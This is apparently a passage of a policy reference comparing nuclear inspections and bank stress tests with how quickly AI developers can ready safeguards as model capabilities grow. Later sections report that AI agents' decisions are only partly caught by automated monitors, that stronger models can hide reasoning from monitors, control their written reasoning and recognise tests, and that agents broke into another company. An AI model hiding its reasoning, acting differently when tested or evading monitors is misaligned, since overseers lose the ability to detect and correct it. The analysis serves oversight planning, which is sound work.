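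Developers could prepare safeguards in the same way. A company that expects a future model to help with a new kind of cyberattack could collect training examples and design the classifier before any model crosses the threshold, then wait for clearer evidence before the more expensive work of building and running the safeguard. If the danger never appeared, the company would have wasted some effort, but much less than if it had done everything in advance.

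Vaccine planners also work backwards from the date when people will need protection. If a safeguard takes seven months to build and a company expects to release a model in February, its engineers have to start in July, probably before the model exists. They have to rely on a forecast of its abilities, and the 2014–15 flu season suggests that some forecasts will be wrong. Doctors could fall back on antiviral drugs that winter because those drugs don't depend on how well the vaccine matches the virus. A developer could likewise keep a protection that doesn't depend on predicting the exact attack, such as limiting who can use the most dangerous features.

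The early American study is another useful model because it measured protection against the virus that was actually spreading. A classifier can pass its tests before launch and then face jailbreaks that the tests did not include. A developer could measure each month how many newly discovered attacks its classifiers stop, and publish the trend. This would be harder than the influenza study because successful attackers have good reason to stay hidden, whereas influenza patients go to a doctor and get tested.

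WHO's forecasters can also draw on virus samples from laboratories all over the world, whereas an AI developer sees mainly the misuse of its own models. However, a developer can postpone the release of its own model, while winter comes whether or not the right vaccine is ready.

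## Reviews that compel action at nuclear plants and banks

FEMA's assessments kept identifying the same gaps for six years, partly because states and cities could spend their grants elsewhere. Nuclear plants and large banks have less choice. If a US nuclear plant does badly in an inspection, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sends more inspectors and can eventually order it to shut down. If a large bank does badly in the Federal Reserve's stress test, it must hold more capital to absorb losses. Both regulators set these consequences before they know who will face them. In 2026, however, both gave the companies they supervise more influence over the tests.

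### Three timetables for nuclear plants

The slowest nuclear review takes place about once a decade. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) recommends a comprehensive review of everything important to a plant's safety. Reviewers compare the plant with today's standards, according to EPRI's *Periodic Safety Reviews (PSRs)*. A plant might meet every condition of its original licence and still fall short, for instance because geologists have since found that local earthquakes can be stronger than its designers thought. National regulators can use the results when deciding whether to renew a licence or let a plant restart after a long shutdown.

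The periodic review happens every ten years, and problems such as a broken pump can't wait that long, so it supplements routine inspections. In the United States, the NRC's Reactor Oversight Process rates every plant each quarter. A separate programme tests the guards with mock attacks.

| Review | How often | What it examines | What a poor result can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic safety review | About every ten years | The whole plant, compared with current standards | Whatever the national regulator requires, including conditions for a new licence |
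| Reactor Oversight Process | Every quarter, and when a serious finding becomes final | Inspection findings and performance figures | More inspections, and in the worst cases an order to shut down |
| Mock attacks | At least every three years | Whether guards can stop a defined attacking force | An obligation to correct the weaknesses |

### How a finding brings closer supervision

The NRC's previous rating system had a reputation for being subjective and inconsistent. It rated each reactor about once every two years. A poor score could put a plant on a Watch List, but this led to little besides more monitoring. The Dresden plant in Illinois spent nearly eight of the system's last ten years on the list, according to *Reactor Oversight Process* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

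The NRC replaced that system in April 2000. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, describes how the present one divides performance into seven "cornerstones", such as preventing events that could lead to an accident, preparing for emergencies and protecting the plant from sabotage. Plant owners report nearly two dozen performance indicators, and inspectors add their own findings. The NRC gives each result a colour:

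- Green means very low significance for safety or security.
- White means low to moderate significance.
- Yellow means substantial significance.
- Red means high significance.

A plant has to correct the problem behind a Green finding, but the NRC then takes no further action. More serious results go into the Action Matrix, which sorts plants into five columns.

| Column | NRC's name for it | Level of oversight |
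|---|---|---|
| 1 | Licensee Response | The standard inspections |
| 2 | Regulatory Response | Extra scrutiny from the NRC's regional office |
| 3 | Degraded Performance | Extra scrutiny from the NRC's regional office |
| 4 | Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone | Heightened attention from the wider agency |
| 5 | Unacceptable Performance | Heightened attention from the wider agency |

Suppose inspectors at a plant in Column 1 discover that a backup generator has been faulty for months. If they grade the finding Green, the plant repairs the generator and stays in Column 1. If they grade it White, the plant moves to Column 2, and regional inspectors come to check whether the managers understood the cause. Further serious findings could move it to Column 3 or beyond. NRC guidance lets regional offices respond as soon as a serious finding is final, without waiting for the end of the quarter.

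Heron's chief executive could grant the safety team twenty-five of the forty engineers it requested. A plant manager can't bargain over an extra inspection in the same way, but has good reason to argue that a White finding should have been Green. Under a binding rule, much of the argument is therefore about the grade rather than the response.

The NRC also has powers that don't depend on the matrix. In October 2026 it told Holtec International, which is trying to restart the closed Palisades plant in Michigan, to fix its safety culture. UA.News' *US regulator warns Holtec over problems at Palisades nuclear plant* reports that inspectors found employees may have been afraid to raise concerns, and that nine of fifteen reactor operator candidates had failed their first licensing exam. Holtec needs licensed operators to run the reactor, and it has a contractual deadline to start supplying electricity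 in March 2027.

### Mock attacks

For security, the NRC sets a design basis threat, which describes the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, including their equipment and tactics. It serves much the same purpose as an AI developer's threat model, except that the regulator writes it and the plant can't narrow it. It also limits what a plant has to pay for, because the plant's guards don't have to be able to defeat an army.

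The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes the 2025 exercises. Inspectors studied the site, tested attacks on a mock-up, and wrote scenarios aimed at its possible weaknesses, with help from serving members of US Special Operations Command. A mock force then tried to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. The normal guards stayed on duty while a second team defended the plant in the exercise.

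The NRC held 33 of these exercises that year, including some at a fuel facility. The defence was effective in 30 and ineffective in two. In the other, the guards prevented the full sabotage but not the loss of some equipment. The eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025 each led only to a Green finding, so a failed defence against a simulated attack was never enough by itself to move a plant to a stricter column.

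Since then the consequences have weakened further. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026) argued that simulated weapons and time-outs can distort exercise results, and that labels such as "ineffective" encouraged plants to treat the exercises as contests. He proposed that a failed exercise should no longer count as a finding, though plants would still have to correct the weaknesses. Plants could also write the scenarios, subject to NRC approval, using targets and attackers' abilities chosen by the NRC. A scoring method developed by the industry would limit how many of those abilities one scenario could combine.

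The commissioners approved the new treatment of results and the larger role for plants in April 2026 (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). They went further than King by directing the NRC to stop running its own exercises after the current three-year cycle and instead observe a single exercise conducted by each plant.

King's paper acknowledged that scenarios might vary in quality, and that people might doubt the independence of a test that a plant had helped to design. The second problem seems more serious because, even if the guards never see the scenario in advance, their employer has little reason to test the weakness that would cost most to fix. The law requires the NRC to reduce any conflict of interest that could influence the results, which will be harder when the plant runs the exercise.

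The nuclear industry made a similar proposal when dissenting NRC staff forced the agency to restore an earlier programme of mock attacks. It suggested that plants test themselves while the NRC observed, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*. The group condemned the new decision in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (April 2026). Allison MacFarlane, a former head of the NRC, cited Japan as a warning in Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (2026). She said that before the Fukushima meltdown, the plant's self-inspections had overlooked safety problems during years of collusion between its operator and the government.

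### Safer reactors and fewer inspections

American reactors have become safer by several measures since the oversight process began. King reports that:

- the yearly number of accident precursors, events or faults that make serious damage to a reactor more likely, fell by about 60% in total over 25 years
- automatic or emergency shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the first five years
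- findings above Green have averaged about 70% fewer a year since 2015 than from 2000 to 2014.

The first two are better evidence because they depend less on how inspectors grade their findings. Some of the fall in serious findings came from changes to the grading of security problems. Plant closures don't explain the trends, which are essentially the same per operating reactor. But every plant came under the new system at once, so there is no comparison group, and plants also installed better equipment during the same period. The oversight process probably helped, but these figures can't show how much.

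Inspectors do find problems that plants miss. One told Nilsen that some of these had been "significant safety findings".

In March 2026 the commissioners used the improvement as a reason to inspect less. Together with other recent changes, their decision cuts the NRC's standard inspection hours by 38%. At a typical site with two reactors, hours would fall from about 2,000 a year to about 1,250. Security inspections will need roughly half their previous resources. One large engineering inspection will happen every three years instead of every year, according to *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026).

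There is a reasonable case for spending less time on areas where inspectors rarely find anything, but it is hard to know when to reverse the cuts. The commissioners said the NRC could inspect more if safety declined significantly, and they expect a broad assessment by December 2028. But fewer inspection hours will tend to produce fewer findings even if plants get no safer. The NRC will also record fewer problems of very low significance, according to its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). It will have to rely more on shutdowns and accident precursors to see whether the cuts have done harm, and these appear only after something has gone wrong.

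### From an imaginary recession to a bank's capital

In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), Michael Barr recalls that the US government first used bank stress tests in 2009 to restore confidence during the financial crisis. Barr worked at the Treasury then and is now a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Federal Reserve tests large banks every year in four steps.

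The Federal Reserve's stress test begins with a hypothetical scenario. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices fall by 39% and share prices fall by 58%. The Federal Reserve then uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses and income over the following nine quarters. Projected losses for the 32 banks in the 2026 test totaled nearly $708 billion (Federal Reserve, 2026).

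Next it calculates how far each bank's capital ratio would fall:

capital ratio = common equity ÷ risk-weighted assets

Common equity is mainly money from shareholders and profits the bank has kept, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Risk-weighted assets count a risky loan more heavily than a safe one. In the 2026 test, the banks' combined ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%.

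Finally, the fall determines each bank's stress capital buffer, the amount it needs above the basic minimum of 4.5%:

buffer = largest fall in the ratio + four quarters of planned dividends, or 2.5% if that is higher

Suppose a bank's capital ratio falls from 12% to 8.5% in the stress test, a drop of 3.5 percentage points. It plans to pay dividends worth another 0.5 points, so its buffer is 4%. Adding this to the 4.5% minimum gives a total requirement of 8.5%. The largest global banks need more.

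If the bank has $200 billion of risk-weighted assets, it needs $17 billion of common equity. The smallest possible buffer would have required $14 billion, so the poor result adds $3 billion to its requirement. The bank doesn't have to raise new equity, because its current ratio of 12% gives it $24 billion. But it can now lose or pay out only $7 billion, instead of $10 billion, before it reaches its requirement. Below that level, rules limit its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

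The penalty grows with the size of the problem and affects the bank's executives personally. A bank can reduce it by taking fewer risks or paying smaller dividends. However, the minimum buffer makes the test less useful for the strongest banks. If a bank's projected fall and dividends add up to 1.5 points, its buffer is 2.5%, and it stays at 2.5% if the total rises to 2.4 points the next year. Fourteen of the 33 banks listed in the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) had the minimum, two of them because they hadn't yet received a buffer based on a test. The highest buffer, at a US subsidiary of Deutsche Bank, was 11.5%.

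The 2026 stress test gave the public information about banks' risks but didn't change any bank's capital buffer. The Federal Reserve had decided in February to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it could use models revised after public comment. Eight banks therefore still have buffers based on the 2024 test. Barr voted against freezing the buffers at what he called "outdated levels" (*Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, 2026).

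### Gaming a test that banks can study

Banks had long wanted to know more about how the test worked. Some of the 12 banks GAO (2024) interviewed asked for more information and complained about the short time they had to meet new requirements. Trade groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024. They had a fair argument, because a bank that can't predict its buffer may hold more capital than it needs, and outsiders can't correct errors in a model they haven't seen.

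On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve's board voted six to one to approve new stress-test rules. The Fed will seek public comment on the scenarios every year and on major changes to the models. From 2028, it will also average the results of two consecutive tests. It expects capital buffers to vary about half as much from year to year, with little effect on the overall amount of capital (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). The trade groups dropped their lawsuit over the tests on 3 December (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

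Barr cast the only dissenting vote. In his 2025 *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, he had argued that disclosure would let banks game the test and give "illusory comfort" about the system's strength. He compared disclosure to handing out an exam in advance, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*.

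A bank could game a published model without breaking any rules. For example, it might hold $100 billion of property loans, on which the model predicts a 6% loss in a recession. The model might predict only a 3% loss on another kind of loan that would also lose 6%. If the bank replaces half its property loans with the other kind, its projected losses fall from $6 billion to $4.5 billion, but its actual losses in a recession would still be $6 billion. Other banks can read the same model and make the same switch, so they could all end up exposed to the risk it underestimates.

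Barr was predicting that banks would game the tests, not reporting gaming he had measured. The Federal Reserve has also kept some protection against it. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the larger loss will count. A bank that arranges its investments to do well in one shock may do badly in the other.

Averaging results over two years removes some random variation, but it also delays the response to a real change. If the bank in the earlier example had a projected fall of only 1.5 points the year before, its average fall would be 2.5 points and its buffer would be 3% instead of 4%. It would need $2 billion less capital just after its risks had increased. The full 4% would apply only after a second poor result.

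### Stronger banks that still failed

Large banks subject to the Federal Reserve's stress test have more than doubled their capital since the test began, an increase of over $1 trillion, according to a Fed statement in TipRanks' *Fed to seek public comment on changes to bank stress tests*. Other rules introduced after the financial crisis also required more capital, so the increase can't all be attributed to the test. The test clearly affects what banks do with their money. After all the banks passed in 2026, large banks announced record dividends and share buybacks.

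The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 showed that capital tests can miss major risks. The bank had invested much of its depositors' money in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. When it revealed losses, customers tried to withdraw their money within days. The bank had grown so quickly that the Federal Reserve wasn't due to stress-test it until the following year. An earlier test might not have helped much, because the main scenarios of the time, like the 2026 scenario, assumed that interest rates would fall in a recession, which makes such bonds more valuable.

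A Federal Reserve review led by Michael Barr concluded in April 2023 that supervisors had seen some of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it failed but hadn't made it fix them quickly enough. Two more large regional banks, Signature Bank and First Republic, failed that spring.

Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, concludes from the recent changes that the Federal Reserve should stop using its stress tests, which he considers increasingly hollow, to set capital requirements. He thinks it should instead use them flexibly to find weaknesses, challenge banks' assumptions and make banks act. This would make the tests harder to game, but a poor result would no longer automatically increase a bank's capital buffer. More would depend on supervisors, who may be slow to act.

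### What makes automatic consequences possible

A regulator can attach an automatic consequence to a result only if people broadly agree on how to measure it. Banks dispute the Federal Reserve's models, but they all calculate capital ratios under the same rules, and a reactor shutdown is easy to verify. There is less agreement on how to test AI models. Heron's developer could promise its safety team forty engineers whenever the share of faults novices correct is at least 30 percentage points higher with a model than without it. Heron's difference was 40 points, so the team would have received the engineers. But the next model's testers would be under pressure to report 29, and they might get that result just by recruiting different participants or putting less effort into elicitation. A company that wants such a rule should have outsiders choose the tasks and keep some of them secret until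 the test.

The NRC and the Federal Reserve can also draw on long records. American nuclear plants are about 42 years old on average, and their owners run many reactors of similar design, so engineers can estimate how much a faulty pump raises the chance of an accident. Banks have data from several recessions. An AI developer may replace a model within months and has no comparable record of how often models with a given test score cause serious harm. It could still set automatic consequences, but would have to choose the scores that trigger them largely by judgement.

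The regulator also needs enough power and independence to impose consequences. The NRC can suspend or revoke a plant's licence, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations to executives who want to release the model. California can fine an AI developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the developer writes that framework. Even strong legal powers don't guarantee strict supervision. The NRC's cuts followed a 2024 law and a 2025 order from President Trump, both of which pushed it to reduce the burden on plants.

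These review systems work best when the danger changes slowly. Banks' loans grew by about 10% in 2025, so a test result from the year before still applies to much of their business. An AI developer that averaged its last two capability reviews might give half the weight to a model it had already replaced.

Cybersecurity is difficult even for nuclear plants. In 2025 it accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants. The NRC expects the number to fall as plants gain experience with fairly new requirements. It has nevertheless decided to inspect cybersecurity every three years instead of every two, and King acknowledged that inspectors might discover weaknesses later if plants didn't find them first.

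## Where AI development outruns the cycle

An AI developer may release two or three models between reviews and finish others that only its staff can use. Whether safeguards are ready before they are needed depends on how much the models improve during the cycle and how large a safety margin the developer left.

### How much margin a 14-month cycle needs

In the worst case, a model reaches the level that triggers action on the day after a review, and the company doesn't find out until the next one. It then has to assess the model, decide what to fund and build the safeguard, while its models keep improving. The following test is this reference's own illustration and doesn't come from any developer's policy:

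safety margin ≥ g × (review interval + assessment + funding decision + lead time)

Here g is the growth in capability per month. Suppose reviews are six months apart, an assessment takes a month, a funding decision takes another, and the safeguard takes six months to build. The total is 14 months.

The growth rate can come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score for each model, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best score would rise about 16 points in 14 months, so the company would need a margin of at least that much.

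In June 2025, the best model on the index was OpenAI's o3-pro, which scored 147.5. By early August 2026, nearly 14 months later, the best score was Claude Fable 5's 162.5. To have a safeguard ready for a model like Fable 5, a company would therefore have had to set its trigger at about o3-pro's level.

Each month in the cycle adds about 1.2 points, whichever stage it falls in. Reviewing every three months instead of every six would remove 3.5 points, as much as taking three months off the building work. But Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so a careful developer would add about three points in case its latest model was better than its score.

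Six months is also a fairly short lead time. Anthropic needed about that long for the quickest projects on its safety roadmap, and larger sets of safeguards have taken much longer. In September 2023, it defined its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which combine tighter security for model weights with protections against the model helping with weapons. It activated them 20 months later, in May 2025. In that time, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose from about 126 to 147.

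Anthropic wasn't building at full speed for all of those 20 months, so a company in a hurry could probably build the protection faster. But Anthropic also started before it had a model that needed it. If it had waited for a review to find one, the 14-month cycle would have become 28 months, and the margin would have had to be 33 points.

### When the growth rate changes

The test fails if a developer sets its margin by an old growth rate. Epoch AI finds that models without step-by-step reasoning improved by 6 points a year. A developer that planned on that rate in mid-2024 would have chosen a margin of 7 points. Reasoning models then arrived, and at 14 points a year they would have used up that margin in six months, possibly before the next review. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration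 to reasoning models.

The models of late 2026 have also exceeded the newer trend. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch AI's data, puts the record at 174, which Fable 5.2 reached in November, five months after Fable 5 scored 162.5. That is about 28 points a year, twice the trend. Five months is a short period, and errors of a few points in either score would change the rate considerably, but the rate matches METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that the true speedup could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

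| Growth in points a year | Where the rate comes from | Margin for a 14-month cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Epoch AI's trend for models without reasoning | 7 |
| 14 | Epoch AI's trend for the best models since September 2024 | 16 |
| 18 | 1.3 times that trend, the low end of METR's range | 21 |
| 28 | Twice that trend, METR's central estimate | 33 |
| 42 | Three times that trend, the high end of METR's range | 49 |

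The last three rows are rough because METR studied one company and used Anthropic's own version of the index. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But people who rely on published results may underestimate growth. A system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 put the speedup at 1.7 times, and METR got a higher figure partly because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

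Whether growth will keep rising depends on what caused the speedup. METR very tentatively attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers work faster will also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that once this is counted, AI's share falls below half. If METR is right, each better model should help build the next one faster. If Tadepalli is right, growth depends more on how quickly Anthropic can add processors. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

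### General ability is a poor measure of danger

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures general ability. A model could gain several points by getting better at programming without becoming more useful to someone growing a pathogen. Training a model on laboratory protocols could make it much more dangerous while barely changing its score. A company that used this test would need a separate growth rate for each threat model, and few of the company's tests have a long enough record to estimate one.

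The points may not be equal in size. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability works like a temperature scale, on which one more degree always means the same thing. The 16 points between 150 and 166 could therefore add more or less danger than the next 16.

Abilities can also appear suddenly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the company gave its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, but the important results began only when it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Pachocki expects more abilities of this kind to emerge at about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them yet.

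A safety margin protects well against steady growth in capabilities. If the ability to design a pathogen arrived as suddenly as the mathematical results did, a model could go from harmless to dangerous in one step, and the margin would help little. Security for model weights would still help, because its protection doesn't depend on what the model can do.

### The same test in effective compute

A developer can run the same test in effective compute, which grows by multiplication. The time a model takes to reach a fourfold rise is

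years to a fourfold rise = log 4 ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms make AI training about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, effective compute quadruples in about nine months even if training computation stays constant. If training computation also grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows 24-fold a year and quadruples in about five months.

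Over a 14-month cycle, effective compute would grow about eightfold from better algorithms alone, or 41-fold with the extra computation included. The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy would have lasted a year at the slower rate and less than seven months at the faster one.

Figures from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cast doubt on both growth rates. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure closely related to perplexity. Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). Training computation may grow four- or fivefold a year for the industry's largest runs, but that rate may not fit Anthropic.

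The sixfold rate for algorithms may be too low. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent improvement had come from algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Ho and colleagues made their estimate before most of the 2026 speedup. If algorithms now advance at twice that pace, efficiency rises 36-fold a year, and effective compute grows fourfold in under five months with no increase in training computation. So five months is still a reasonable guess for the faster case, even if the fourfold figure for growth in computation is wrong.

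Laws with a fixed computing threshold have the same problem. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss highly capable models, and that because of it the rules had not covered OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, another AI company. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, which would probably bring more of its own models under regulation.

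Kaplan's data also shows how much a developer can miss by measuring only one stage of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. A planner who tracked only pretraining loss would have seen almost no growth in the eight months between the oldest and the newest, even though the 10-point gain on the index used up more than half of a 16-point margin. Pretraining loss can even put models in the wrong order. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 to o3's 149.

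### New models every two months

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. Opus 5.5 followed 60 days later, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came 48 days after that. The table below lists the autumn's releases alongside models the companies had trained but not released. The Claude release dates come from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, and the training dates from The Indian Express. The last two rows draw on 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the charts that Kaplan and Pachocki published.

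| Date in 2026 | Model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| August to September | Anthropic's Model 3 finishes training | Unreleased on 5 November |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Released |
| September to October | Anthropic's Model 4 finishes training | Unreleased on 5 November |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Released |
| November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Released |
| November | An Anthropic model that scores well above Fable 5.2 | Unreleased on 5 December |
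| November | An OpenAI model newer than GPT-6.2 Astra | Unreleased on 22 November |

Some rows may describe the same model, because METR used codenames and Anthropic could have released Model 3 or Model 4 under another name. Even so, a team that started a six-month project on the day Opus 5 came out would finish on 24 January 2027, after at least two more rounds of releases. It would have to check whether a classifier designed around Opus 5 still worked on Fable 5.2. Identity checks and security for model weights would carry over more easily.

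The time between training and release matters too. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic didn't announce the model until 7 April. Its chief executive later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches.

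Customers can't misuse a model before it is released, so for threats from customers the clock in the margin test can reasonably start at release. For stolen weights, sabotage by a misaligned model and automated research, the clock has to start when staff begin using the model. If a company reviewed those threats only at release, after four months of internal use, its 14-month cycle would in effect be 18 months. At 14 points a year, it would need a margin of 21 points.

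Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's next internal model is already some way ahead of GPT-6.2 in pretraining. An outside reviewer who studies only released models will therefore tend to underestimate both current capabilities and the pace of progress.

### When Claude leads the research

By August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. On more than 90% of the work, including that 26%, Claude did at least large parts under close direction. Anthropic found no area of the work in which Claude operated fully autonomously.

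The number of agents makes this work hard to supervise. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic studied more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time. Its monitors blocked one in every 47,000 of the agents' more than one billion decisions, or over 21,000 in total. People could not have checked a billion decisions, so Anthropic had to automate most of the monitoring. The blocking rate doesn't show how many bad decisions the monitors missed.

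The agents are also taking on longer tasks. Anthropic writes that the length of task a model can complete reliably has been doubling about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks that take a person 12 hours. If that pace held through a 14-month cycle, models at the end of it could manage tasks that take a person about 136 hours, or more than three working weeks. If a developer designed its oversight for agents working half a day at a time, the agents would be working unsupervised for much longer by the time the oversight was ready.

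Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do almost all of it by the end of that year. This is weak evidence because it rests on about a year of one company's ratings. But a 14-month cycle starting in December 2026 would end in February 2028, after both dates.

### Findings that arrive late

The test assumes that a company learns of a problem at its next review, but some problems take longer to find. Anthropic took about three months to notice the first of its cybersecurity incidents, and it ran contractors' conversations without its biological weapons filters for eleven months. At 14 points a year, the best models would have gained 3.5 points in the first period and 13 in the second. For those contractors, the lapse was no better than introducing the filters eleven months late, and it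 would have used up most of a 16-point margin.

Outside reviews add further delay. On 8 May, METR published its review of the automated research section in Anthropic's February 2026 report. The strongest model the section covered, Claude Opus 4.6, scores 155.0 on Epoch AI's index. By May, OpenAI had released a model that scores 161.7, and Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. METR's criticism of the section's reasoning was still useful for the next report, but any reassurance about the models was already out of date.

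Studies with human participants are even slower. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes trials like the one in Heron's review, in which novices simulate the main steps in making a biological weapon with or without a model's help.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

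By the time the results appeared in February 2026, the best score on Epoch AI's index had risen from 147.5 to 156.2, and by November it was 174. The trial is still good evidence about the models it tested, and a reason not to infer danger directly from benchmark scores. But it is weak evidence about whether Fable 5.2 would help the same people. With 153 participants, it could also have missed a modest benefit from the older models.

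A null result like this one stops being useful sooner than a positive one would. If the trial had found that mid-2025 models helped novices a great deal, a developer could fairly assume that later models would help at least as much and start building safeguards at once. A finding of no significant help supports relaxing only until a clearly better model appears, which in 2026 has taken a few months at most.

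### Whether safety work speeds up too

AI could also speed up testing and safety research, which should shorten the cycle as capability grows. There is good evidence for part of this argument, such as the speed of Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave AI agents an open safety problem, whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The company measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, Anthropic says the result did not transfer cleanly to models at production scale, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

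Those rules probably explain much of the speed, because an agent can try hundreds of ideas when each attempt is scored within minutes. But nobody has a reliable score for the problem that worries safety researchers most, a model that hides its aims, because a model that hides them well produces the same results as one with no hidden aims.

OpenAI has published a forecast by Pachocki, who expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring but thinks this progress is unlikely to be fast enough to allow the full possible speedup in pretraining. This is only a forecast, but Pachocki can see both kinds of work from the inside, and OpenAI, his employer, would benefit from the opposite conclusion. The division of computing power also favours capability. Anthropic gave safety about 6% of its research computing in July, so a tool that doubled the productivity of all its research would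 add far more to capability work than to safety work in absolute terms.

Some safeguards also weaken as models improve. According to IT之家, Kaplan acknowledged that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning internally, where monitors that read its written reasoning can't detect it, and that Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Pachocki expects today's main methods of checking alignment to get worse as well.

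In the same report, models built on larger pretraining runs behaved better in tests. Automated scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan warned that these models are also better at recognizing tests, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

### Which stages can get shorter

Automation helps less than it may seem to when people still do some of the steps. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this as a case of Amdahl's law, which states that when one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts limit the overall speed. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and the typical engineer merges about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. People can't read code that quickly, so human review has become the bottleneck.

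Automated review recovers some of that time. Anthropic found that having Claude check every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its main website. People or later tests would still have had to find the rest.

In its first weeks, a cyber defence project using Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software around the world. Anthropic says the main difficulty then shifted from finding flaws to patching them. An AI company can speed up the search, but the organisations that run the software still have to install the patches.

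Under the margin test, automating much of the work may not be enough to keep up with faster capability growth. If AI makes half of the assessment and building work ten times as fast, those two stages shrink from seven months to just under four, and the whole cycle from 14 months to about 11. But if capability growth has meanwhile doubled to 28 points a year, the company needs a margin of 25 points, up from 16.

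If the company also checks its models every month instead of every six months, the cycle takes less than six months, and the margin falls to about 14 points even at the faster growth rate. Automated tests make monthly checks realistic, as long as each check only has to show whether a model has reached the trigger level and doesn't require a full report. The rushed testing of 2024 came from trying to do thorough work on a short timetable.

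This favourable result depends on the assumption that half of the building work can go ten times as fast. That may be about right for a new classifier, but it is much too optimistic for a secure data centre.

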